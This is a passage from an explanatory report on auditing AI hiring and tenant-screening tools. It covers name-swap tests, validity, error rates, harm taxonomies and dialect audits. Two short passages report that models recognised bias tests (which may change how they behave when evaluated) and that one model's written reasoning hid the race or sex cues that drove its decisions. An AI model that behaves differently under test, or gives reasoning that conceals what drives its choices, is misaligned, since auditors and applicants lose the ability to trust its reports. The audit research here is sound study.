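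Language models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of a set of near-identical applications, the models identified it as a bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked every such set as a tie, even when the applications differed only in a hobby. Ties are reasonable for near-identical applications, so the researchers could not tell whether recognising the test had changed any rankings. An auditor would still do well to hide the comparison by mixing stronger and weaker candidates. When the researchers did this, the models mentioned a bias test unprompted only 2% of the time.

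A model can also favour one group in one decision and a different group in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Under the main instruction, every model's estimates were on average 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o mini estimated $899 more for men when it acted as a regular recruiter, although it had passed women more often in Gao and colleagues' audit.

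The applicant's sex did not explain the whole salary gap. The résumés also described men with words such as "technical lead" and women with words such as "people manager", and an employer might reasonably pay those two people differently. Keita and colleagues ran a smaller test of four models in which both sexes had the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the models when they acted as a regular recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

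### Adding a real employer to the test

Most of these tests give the model much less information than a real employer would. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether that matters in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real résumés with different names and an instruction not to discriminate. In the simple version of the test, the models showed almost no bias.

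The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all began to favour Black candidates, with gaps in interview rates of 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

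Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap remained after they deleted that language. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either trait, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the bias.

Context can change the direction of the bias as well as its size. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, and told them each candidate's race directly. Inclusive wording in job advertisements led the models to favour non-white candidates, while mentions of "cultural fit" led the models to penalise those candidates.

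Giving a model a relevant number may reduce bias more reliably than giving it a general description of the person. Salinas and colleagues collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4 to 42 prompts, including requests for advice on a starting salary. Names associated with Black women got the worst results overall. Adding general details about the person sometimes narrowed the gaps between names and sometimes widened them, but adding a relevant figure, such as the candidate's previous salary, removed most of the gaps.

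An auditor should therefore test a tool with the deployer's own instructions, job advertisements and cut-off, because a result from a bare prompt, even a reassuring one, may not hold in actual use. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so the five newer models might still show a gap in a more realistic setting.

### Checking one decision at a time

An average gap doesn't tell a rejected applicant whether her own race or sex made the difference. In August 2026, Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposed a way to check each decision separately. The auditor takes a real application, changes the protected traits and their known proxies to the values of the favoured group, and scores it again:

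$$\Delta = \text{original score} - \text{score after the change}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the traits lowered the applicant's score. The auditor flags the decision if changing the traits moves the applicant across the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the mechanic's score rises from 57 to 62 when her traits are changed. Her $\Delta$ is −5, and the auditor flags her rejection. Another applicant's score might rise by more, from 30 to 45, but the auditor wouldn't flag that rejection because the applicant would fail either way.

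Barach tested the method on a model trained on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. The protected traits changed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that should have been passes. An auditor who reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of those wrongful rejections, compared with 6% for an auditor who chose cases by group membership.

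That would save reviewers a lot of time, but the test was easy because Barach defined a biased decision as one that changes when the traits change, then used the size of that change to find such decisions. Barach also trained the model on sex and race, which a vendor's tool may never receive as inputs. The explanations are less exact than the scores. In one worked case, the score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, but the three traits the method identified as causes accounted for only 21.5 points of that 38.2-point rise.

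The method misses any proxy the auditor hasn't listed. After Barach corrected every flagged decision, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Education and working hours, which Barach had counted as merit, also carried information about sex.

### What a name stands for

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so an employer who rejects Lakisha might be reacting to the class her name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues tested whether individual first names mattered within each race and sex, and could not show that they did. These checks make class a less likely explanation for human employers' behaviour, but Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their test of language models cannot separate class from race.

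Other signals have the same problem. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided using membership of minority organisations as a signal because they thought it would convey more than race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group can lead an auditor to different estimates of the gap. Sometimes the model does not detect the signal. When Keita and colleagues checked a sample of their résumés, four models identified the group almost every time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined.

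Karvonen and Marks found a way to test whether a model treats a detail on a résumé as a sign of race. They removed candidates' names and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges, but colleges also differ in prestige, so this alone didn't show that race was responsible. The researchers then altered the parts of the models' internal calculations that tracked race and sex, which they had located using other examples. The gap shrank sharply, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible. This method requires access to the model's inner workings.

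### Rules that treat everyone alike

The most serious limit of the test is that a tool can pass it and still shut out most of a group. For example, a tool that rejects everyone who lives far from work will give applicants named Emily and Lakisha the same answer when the auditor gives them the same address, even though distance can be a proxy for race.

Deleting names from applications has a similar result. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a tool that never sees a name will always pass a name-swap test, even if it picks up race or sex from something else. When they removed names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, the impact ratios barely changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the wording of résumés still revealed people's identities after the obvious identifiers were removed. Salinas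 and colleagues' remedy for unequal salary advice has the same weakness. If a woman's last employer underpaid her, the tool may treat all names alike and still recommend a low salary for her.

Invented applications make these rules harder to find. In real life, race and sex are linked to where people live, how long they have worked and what they studied. An auditor who gives every invented applicant the same résumé deliberately breaks those links. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tries to preserve them by building 60,800 résumés from US population statistics. It divides the effect of a protected trait into a part that passes through qualifications, such as education and experience, and a part that passes through proxies, such as name and address.

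Suppose an average applicant from group A scores 70 and one from group B scores 60. Giving the group A applicant group B's typical qualifications lowers the score to 64, while giving that applicant group B's names and addresses instead lowers it to 67. Qualifications therefore account for 6 points if the auditor changes them first (70 to 64) and 7 if second (67 to 60). Yu and colleagues average the two, so qualifications account for 6.5 points of the gap and the proxies, names and addresses, account for the other 3.5.

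This tells the auditor much more than a name swap would, but someone still has to decide which features count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues treat an address as a proxy, while the employer who found that people living nearby stayed longer in the job might call it a qualification.

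## Testing whether the tool works and who bears its errors

Some researchers think auditors should test whether a tool does what its vendor claims before they compare its results across groups. For example, a hiring tool should count an applicant's address as a qualification only if it helps predict how the person will do the job. A useless score harms everyone rejected because of it, whatever their race or sex, and the employer or landlord who pays for it gains nothing.

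*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that academics, journalists and lawmakers tend to assume that AI products work, and so skip straight to other ethical questions. To challenge this assumption, it sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Some products attempted the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a person's appearance. Others had design faults, broke down in real use, or never had the abilities their vendors advertised. It also describes the case of Davone Jackson, whom the tenant-screening company RealPage wrongly reported as having an arrest record. He lost the chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter.

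Raji and colleagues think products that don't work should not be on the market, though people can weigh the costs and benefits of those that do. They criticize audits of hiring tools for concentrating on the four-fifths rule and rarely mentioning whether anyone has validated the product. They add that poor performance is often easier to measure than other harms, which makes the results harder to deny. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested phone-interview software that produced a score for English competence even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese.

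A tool that doesn't work can still look fair. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. They treated groups alike partly because they barely distinguished between candidates.

### Reliability and validity

Industrial psychologists, who study how employers select staff, have worried for decades about whether personality tests predict job performance. Rhea and colleagues cite a 1965 review that found little evidence that they do, although employers went on using the tests. Psychologists became more accepting in the 1990s but still disagree about how much the tests predict.

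Psychologists ask for two things from a test. Reliability is the consistency of its scores, and validity is the degree to which it measures or predicts what it is said to measure or predict. In the classical theory of testing, each score is a true value plus some error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}$$

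Nobody can see the true scores, so a tester measures the same people twice and correlates the results. The tester can repeat the test later, use an equivalent version of it, or give it in a different setting. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A common standard is at least 0.80 for comparing groups and at least 0.90, preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals.

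A test's reliability limits its validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.25 can have a correlation of at most 0.5. A reliable test can still fail to predict performance. A tape measure gives nearly the same height every time, but height doesn't predict who will be a good bookkeeper.

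The most direct test of validity is to score applicants, hire some with high scores and some with low scores, and later compare their scores with their job performance. Few employers want to hire low scorers for an experiment. They can test current staff instead, but those people have already passed a selection process, so the results may not hold for all applicants. An outsider can check reliability much more easily than validity.

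### An audit of two personality tools

Rhea and colleagues checked the reliability of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job seeker's personality from a résumé or social media profile. Both use the DiSC model of personality, which scores dominance, influence, steadiness and a fourth trait, usually called conscientiousness. The DiSC website recommends against using these scores to screen job applicants. Humantic AI also scores the "Big Five" traits, which psychologists have studied much more than the DiSC traits. Both vendors advertised accuracy of 80% or more but said little about how they had measured it.

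The researchers tested only the vendors' assumptions, such as that a person's personality is the same whether their résumé is a PDF or plain text. They did not test whether personality predicts job performance. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied résumés and 92 supplied LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted different versions of this material, changing one feature at a time as far as they could. They then correlated the rankings from each pair of versions. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits.

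| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.233 to 0.526 | −0.310 to 0.297 |
| Same résumé scored about a month later | no change | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

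Crystal's steadiness score rose from about 30 to about 60 for two people when their résumés changed from plain text to PDF, and roughly halved for two others. Humantic AI handled different file formats well, but adding a LinkedIn link changed its rankings drastically. The researchers found that the software took information from the linked profile and associated that profile with the applicant's email address. When they later submitted a document containing only the email address, the software produced the same personality scores.

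Some of these figures are stronger evidence than others. People may edit their LinkedIn profiles over several months, which could explain some of the change in the last row. The résumés with and without links were also scored about four months apart, although Humantic AI's scores for unchanged résumés barely changed in a month. Humantic AI's comparison of résumés and profiles covers only the 27 people whose original résumés did not mention LinkedIn. Crystal's results for the same comparison are stronger evidence because the researchers submitted both documents on the same day.

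The audit shows that neither product, as it worked in 2021, was reliable enough for decisions about individuals. It can't show how many people lost an interview because of a file format, since the students were not typical of all job seekers and the researchers did not test the scores that match candidates to jobs. The audit cost only about $3,000 in subscriptions and needed no help from the vendors.

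### The same test on language models

More recent studies have found similar instability in language models that score résumés. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some clearly better qualified than others. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with extra wording, as paragraphs, in prose polished by AI, and with the jumbled layout that can result when software extracts text from a document. A program checked that the qualifications stayed the same.

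The researchers then asked six small, freely available models to score each résumé separately. Putting both candidates' résumés in the same new style changed how their scores compared in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases. Some of these changes turned a tie into a preference, so the better candidate did not always lose out, but an applicant's chances still shouldn't depend this much on a template.

The most accurate of the six, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs but changed 29.6% of its comparisons when the résumés' style changed. A simple keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its comparisons, partly because the rewritten résumés kept the same key phrases. Though more consistent, the program wasn't much use because it put the stronger candidate ahead in only 49% of pairs.

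Larger models are better at recognising the stronger candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* without needing data on job performance. They wrote résumés that exactly met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions. They then added or removed one to three qualifications to create pairs in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications and at least one more.

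When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which AI model had written the résumés. GPT-4o mini did so in only 50% to 59%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 99% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 86% to 97%. For most models, mistakes were usually refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate. In a smaller test on real résumés, the models' accuracy was 9 percentage points lower on average.

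The newest models in this study date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But even a perfect result would show only that a model identifies the qualifications an employer asked for. The employer would still need evidence that people with those qualifications do better work.

### False records in tenant reports

Tenant-screening reports can also simply get the facts wrong. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022) describes how screening companies gather eviction and criminal records from more than 13,000 courts, often through data brokers, and use software to match them to applicants. Some search by surname and first initial alone, which can attach a stranger's record to a renter. Hispanic, Asian and Black renters face a higher risk because they are more likely to share a surname with someone else. For example, 26 surnames cover a quarter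 of the Hispanic population.

A record can also mislead when it belongs to the right person. A landlord may file an eviction case and then drop it or lose, but the report may show only the filing. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records from 12 states that found that, on average, 22% of a state's cases were ambiguous or false. Most of the false ones were repeated filings by one landlord against the same tenant, which can make one dispute look like several. Some states delete unresolved cases and others keep them, so a renter in South Carolina may have a filing on their report when a renter in the same position in Nebraska does not.

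Nobody knows how often screening companies match records to the wrong person. The CFPB found no definitive analysis, and the thousands of complaints it received about inaccurate information can't be used to calculate an error rate, because many renters never see their reports and those whose reports are correct have no reason to complain. According to Money, there were about 4,500 complaints that companies had failed to review and correct errors within the 30 days the law allows.

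That law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires companies that compile these reports to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A company can make a mistake without breaking this rule, as long as its procedures were reasonable. In 2021, the CFPB took the view that matching records by name alone was not reasonable. RealPage had already paid $3 million in 2018 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's accusation that it linked renters to other people's criminal records.

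Stricter matching is possible. In 2018, after a lawsuit by several states, the national credit bureaus began requiring a matching name, address, and either date of birth or Social Security number before adding a public record to a credit report. The change removed all civil judgments and nearly half of tax liens from credit reports. Tenant-screening companies did not adopt this standard. Checking records by hand can cost seven times as much as collecting them automatically, and the CFPB argues that the market rewards companies for finding more negative information, even if it is less accurate.

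An auditor can test for these errors by sampling reports, finding the original court files, and counting how many records belong to the applicant and show how the case ended. The auditor needs the full report for this, not just the score or recommendation.

Even if every record were correct, tenant screening reports might not predict how tenants will behave. The CFPB found no independent or publicly available evidence that they reliably do. A history of paying rent on time seems more relevant than most of what the reports contain, but industry estimates suggest the consumer reporting system has this information for only about 2% of renters.

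### Two error rates that conflict

Even a tool that predicts fairly well will make mistakes, and these may fall more heavily on one group. Suppose a tool flags renters whom it expects to default on their rent, and the landlord rejects everyone it flags. An auditor can measure its mistakes in two ways:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{good tenants whom the tool flags}}{\text{all good tenants}}$$

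$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged renters who would default}}{\text{all flagged renters}}$$

A good tenant cares most about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly rejected, while the landlord cares about precision, which is how often a warning is correct. It seems reasonable to want both to be equal across groups. But if the groups default at different rates, a tool that gives some false warnings can usually make both equal only by catching a larger share of the defaulters in one group than in the other.

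In a hypothetical example, a tool screens two groups of 1,000 renters, with 200 future defaulters in group A and 100 in group B. It flags 60% of the future defaulters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 200 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Good tenants | 800 | 900 |
| Good tenants flagged | 120 | 60 |
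| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

The tool's warnings are equally accurate for both groups, but a good tenant in group A is more than twice as likely to get a false warning as a good tenant in group B. Comparing selection rates would not reveal much of a problem, because the tool passes 760 people in group A and 880 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.86.

The conflict follows from the arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would default (its base rate), $t$ the share of defaulters the tool catches, and $v$ its precision. In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $tpN$ defaulters. For these to make up a share $v$ of everyone flagged, it must also flag $tpN(1-v)/v$ good tenants. Dividing by the number of good tenants, $(1-p)N$, gives:

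$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times t\times\frac{1-v}{v}$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same for both groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are a tool whose warnings are always right and one that catches no defaulters.

The vendor could lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7% by wrongly flagging only 53 of its good tenants. If the tool still caught 120 defaulters, its precision for group A would rise to 69% while group B's stayed at 50%, so a warning about someone in group B would be less trustworthy. To keep group A's precision at 50% as well, the tool could catch only 53 of the group's 200 defaulters, or 27%, compared with 60% in group B. An imperfect tool therefore cannot satisfy an auditor who demands equality on all three measures.

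For renters, the false positive rate is a more useful measure of harm than precision, because it measures the share of good tenants who lose a home. Auditors should publish precision too, since a landlord who knows that half of the warnings are wrong may decide not to reject applicants automatically.

Both measures also depend on accurate records of who defaulted. Raji and colleagues warn that work on fairness often takes the accuracy of such records for granted. Suppose that 40 of the 120 flagged "defaulters" in group A had paid their rent, but were counted as defaulters because their landlords had filed eviction cases and later dropped them. The tool would then have wrongly flagged 160 of 840 good tenants, or 19%, and its precision would be 33%. An auditor who treated every eviction filing as a default would miss these errors. The CFPB cites evidence that Black women are evicted more often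 than any other group, possibly even after accounting for unpaid rent, so this mistake could affect some groups more than others.

### Predicting housing from caseworkers' notes

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, April 2026) measured both accuracy and unequal errors in another area of housing, services for homeless people. It used records of 471 people whom a non-profit had helped on the streets between 2019 and 2021. Models predicted the best housing each person would reach by 2021: none, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional home, or permanent supportive housing.

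The researchers compared a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, with versions of Meta's Llama language model. Some versions also received summaries of the outreach workers' notes. For each housing outcome, the researchers measured how often the model correctly predicted it for people who had reached it. They then compared the rate for each racial group and each sex with the rate for everyone. The table shows the average and largest gaps, in percentage points, for the random forest and the larger Llama model.

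| Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama, untrained for the task | 23.2% | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama, untrained, with notes | 30.8% | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama, trained on past cases | 70.2% | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama, trained, with notes | 68.6% | 2.1 | 9.7 |

The untrained model without notes had the smallest average gap, but it was less accurate than random guessing among the four outcomes. Training tripled its accuracy but widened the gaps. The data had about four men for every woman, and the researchers think the model learned to predict men's outcomes better. Adding notes to the trained model narrowed the gaps and slightly lowered its accuracy.

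Lee and colleagues conclude that training and notes together can improve both accuracy and fairness, which is true compared with the random forest. But they tested the models on only 15% of the records, or about 71 people. The 1.6-point fall in accuracy after adding notes amounts to about one person. If the test group had the same mix as the full data, it contained about 14 women spread across four outcomes, so one changed prediction could move a gap by many points. When the researchers told the trained model with notes to focus especially on each person's earlier housing, its accuracy stayed the same but the largest gap rose from 9.7 to 47 points. They suggest that this instruction disrupted how the model had learned to weigh the evidence, but in a test this small, changed predictions for very few people could cause such a rise.

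The models also learned who had received housing, which may differ from who needed it most. If past decisions were discriminatory, an accurate model could help repeat that discrimination.

### Valid tools that discriminate

Critics object to testing whether a tool works before testing whether it discriminates, because a tool can work well and still discriminate. Castleman and colleagues treat validity and fairness as separate properties for this reason. When they had models choose between equally qualified candidates, the models generally chose white men least often. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising a stronger candidate but still showed such differences between groups, while GPT-5 showed almost none.

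Defenders of validity testing can reply that a valid tool should also ignore irrelevant details, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. Castleman and colleagues tested this by letting the models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates. When the candidates' race and sex were apparent, most models still picked one in more than 10% of pairs. By this broader definition, a model that favours women or Black candidates over equally qualified men or white candidates is not fully valid.

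This reply works for irrelevant details, but not for a proxy that predicts the outcome, such as distance from work. A tool that uses distance could pass a validity test and still reject more Black applicants, and the employer might then have a business justification to offer in court. The tool in the rental example also has predictive power, yet it rejects good tenants in group A at more than twice the rate of those in group B.

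Auditors therefore have good reason to test reliability early, since testing it takes little effort and a tool whose results change with the file format is unfit to judge people. But evidence of validity can take years to collect, and applicants may suffer unequal treatment in the meantime. Webster proposes that nobody should use a résumé-screening system until an audit has tested it for both competence and bias.

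## Testing a wider list of harms, and who should choose the list

A tool can predict well, treat every group alike and still harm applicants in ways that none of these tests would find. A deaf applicant may be unable to take a spoken interview. Another applicant may give up halfway through a timed game and never receive a score for an auditor to compare. Some auditors therefore ask the people a tool affects what could go wrong before deciding what to measure.

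In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum, O'Neil (2023) explains that audits at ORCAA, the company O'Neil founded, begin by asking for whom a system could fail. Deployers often care most about accuracy, efficiency or profit, and O'Neil argues that these priorities may not cover what worries a job applicant. Goodman, who defends comparing groups' outcomes, also recommends an ethical risk assessment before the bias audit.

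### Five kinds of harm

An auditor can start from an existing taxonomy, a sorted list of harms. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five types.

Representational harms occur when a system reinforces the lower standing of a social group. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. A landlord who looks up an applicant's name might see such an advertisement even if the applicant has no arrest record. Software that labels a non-binary applicant as a man or a woman also causes representational harm.

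Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a marginalised group. Examples include software that ranks men's résumés above women's and housing advertisements that never reach some renters. Auditors who compare selection rates or swap names are mostly looking for allocative harms.

Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some groups. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognition software got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Today's software may do better, but if an interview tool scores transcripts, mistakes like these garble applicants' answers before it scores them.

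Interpersonal harms include loss of privacy or control, as well as damage to relationships between people. For example, a landlord may accept applications only through an app that collects renters' personal data.

Social system harms affect society as a whole. For example, if rental sites steered most of a city's Black renters to the same few districts, each renter might find a decent flat, but the city would become more segregated.

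One fault can cause several of these harms. If interview software gets an applicant's words wrong because of their accent, the applicant gets worse service, may feel that the employer doesn't want people who speak that way, and may not get the job.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their list has gaps. It draws mainly on academic research, which leaves out much of what community groups have said about these systems, and most of that research is Eurocentric. They also warn that a list can stop people from imagining harms that aren't on it. They tested drafts with product managers, engineers, researchers and ethicists from their own networks, rather than with job applicants or renters.

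Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, started from a public database of more than 1,500 incidents and issues instead of research papers. They wanted a list that the general public could use to report harms. Its nine types are physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, reputation, finances, civil liberties, society, politics and the environment. If a screening company wrongly reported that a renter had been evicted, the renter would suffer reputational harm, which Shelby and colleagues include among interpersonal harms. Users of the newer list also mark whether each harm has happened or is only likely.

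Starting from incidents keeps the list close to real events, but someone has to notice a harm before it can enter a database. The mechanic who never saw the job advertisement can't report a harm they don't know about. The nine main types also leave out services that work worse for some groups, so an auditor who used only this list could easily forget to test how well a system handles different accents.

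### Drawing up a list for one tool

ORCAA draws up a separate list of harms for each tool and each way of using it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes the basic idea as identifying how a system could hurt people and then working out how to monitor for those harms. The auditor uses a grid called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from the work of bioethicist Ben Mepham, with the affected groups along one side and their concerns along the other.

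The auditor first identifies who uses the tool, on whom, and for which decisions. Next, the auditor asks each group how the tool could fail and how that would affect them. The auditor then checks which concerns are real, ranks them, and chooses a test and a remedy for the most serious ones.

In 2020 ORCAA followed this procedure for HireVue, a company whose software used recorded interview answers and games to score early-career applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. In the arrangement ORCAA examined, the highest-ranked applicants went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer considered the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists the people and groups it consulted, including HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants.

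These conversations led to checks for problems that a comparison of scores would have missed. The software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. HireVue found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, mainly because minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." The company began scoring short answers by software, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. But ORCAA does not report what scores those applicants then received, so it is unclear whether the change helped or hurt them.

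HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment after starting it, but it could not see who had decided not to start. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reports a concern that if some groups are less comfortable being interviewed by software, HireVue's existing data may underrepresent them.

ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which fixes it had made. ORCAA also checked the software's scores against those of trained reviewers and psychometric tests, rather than against people's later job performance.

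The audit was least conclusive about disability. HireVue often had no record of which applicants were disabled, so it could not routinely compare their scores with those of other applicants. None of the outside organisations that ORCAA names specifically represented deaf or blind applicants.

An auditor who repeated the exercise today for a video interview tool could give disabled applicants several rows in the grid, because the tool may fail different applicants in different ways. The following list is an example, and the auditor would revise it after talking to the applicants.

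| Who could be harmed | How the tool could fail them | What the auditor could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf applicants | The tool plays spoken questions or scores only spoken answers | How many get another kind of interview, how long they wait, and how many progress |
| Applicants who stammer | Long pauses lower the score, or the recording stops too soon | The change in score when a speaker gives the same answers with and without a stammer |
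| Blind applicants | A game requires them to tap moving objects | The share of tasks that blind testers can complete |
| Autistic applicants | A vague question has several reasonable readings | Scores and completion rates before and after the vendor rewords the question |
| Applicants with unfamiliar accents | The software mishears their words | The difference between scores for the automatic transcript and a corrected one |

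When ORCAA ranks concerns, it asks which would be a "dealbreaker" for somebody. A deaf applicant who can't take the interview loses the chance at the job, so this failure should rank above a small drop in scores that affects many more people.

An alternative interview solves the problem only if it gives the applicant a chance to advance. HireVue explains on a help page that some clients let applicants answer in sign language, but that these videos receive no score. If the employer invites the people with the highest scores, an applicant without a score depends on someone remembering to watch the video.

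The auditor should therefore count everyone the employer invited to take the assessment, including those who never finished. Suppose an employer invites 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom have disclosed a speech disability. Of those 100, 60 finish and 30 pass. Of the other 900, 810 finish and 405 pass. Half of the finishers in each group pass, so the impact ratio among finishers is 1.00. Among everyone invited, 30% of the applicants with a speech disability pass, compared with 45% of the others, a ratio of 0.67. If 30 of the 40 applicants with a speech disability who didn't finish took a live interview instead, and 15 of them passed, both groups would have a pass rate of 45%.

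O'Neil compares the finished list to an aeroplane's cockpit. Each serious concern gets a dial with a "redline" marking the point at which the deployer should act. In O'Neil's invented example, a student loan system counts as fair if average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups after accounting for credit scores. This rule is easy to check, but someone has to decide that credit scores are a legitimate reason for a difference. The renters who sued SafeRent, for example, objected to its use of credit history.

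*Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide presentation published by the California State Assembly, describes a settlement that set binding targets for Meta to reduce one such harm. The US government had sued Meta because its system showed housing advertisements unequally by race and sex. The settlement required Meta to bring the audience that actually saw an advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. It measured the gap using the earth mover's distance, the smallest amount of change needed to make one distribution match another. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the actual one, the distance would be 8 percentage points. The targets became stricter over time, and an independent monitor checked the results.

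### Testing whether a chatbot serves everyone equally well

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) shows how an outsider can measure poor service from a chatbot with no access beyond being able to send it questions.

The auditor chooses a chatbot and collects real questions from its users. The auditor then rewrites each question in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot, and compares the quality of the answers. The standard for quality depends on the chatbot's purpose. For example, refusing to answer is a failure for a shopping assistant, but a tutor may be right to refuse to give away a solution.

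The rewriting is the easiest step to get wrong. Earlier researchers used pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one that paid workers had rewritten in standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also made the tweets more formal and removed swear words, although their instructions were to leave most swearing in. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewritten version. A model might respond badly to the swearing, and an auditor could mistake this for a reaction to the dialect.

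Harvey and colleagues instead used a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists. They tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with questions that Amazon had published, rewritten in five dialects. They also removed capital letters and punctuation and added typing errors, since few people write perfectly to a chatbot. This produced 720 different questions.

The researchers recorded whether Rufus gave a wrong answer and whether it seemed unsure, for example by asking for more details. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English, and typing errors widened the gaps.

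Much of the problem came from product questions that left out the verb "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus got 25 of 36 such questions wrong, searching for other products instead of answering. When the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong 6 times out of 108. A developer can use a result this specific to train the chatbot to recognise when the verb is missing.

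An auditor could test a letting agent's chatbot in the same way by asking whether a flat is available in June, with and without the verb. A renter who gets a list of other flats instead of an answer may assume the first one has gone. But Harvey and colleagues tested only a shopping assistant, so their figures don't show how often letting or recruitment chatbots fail. A program also produced their questions, so the results are evidence about text written in a dialect rather than the people who speak it. The researchers would prefer auditors to collect questions from real speakers where they can afford to.

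### Asking who set the goal

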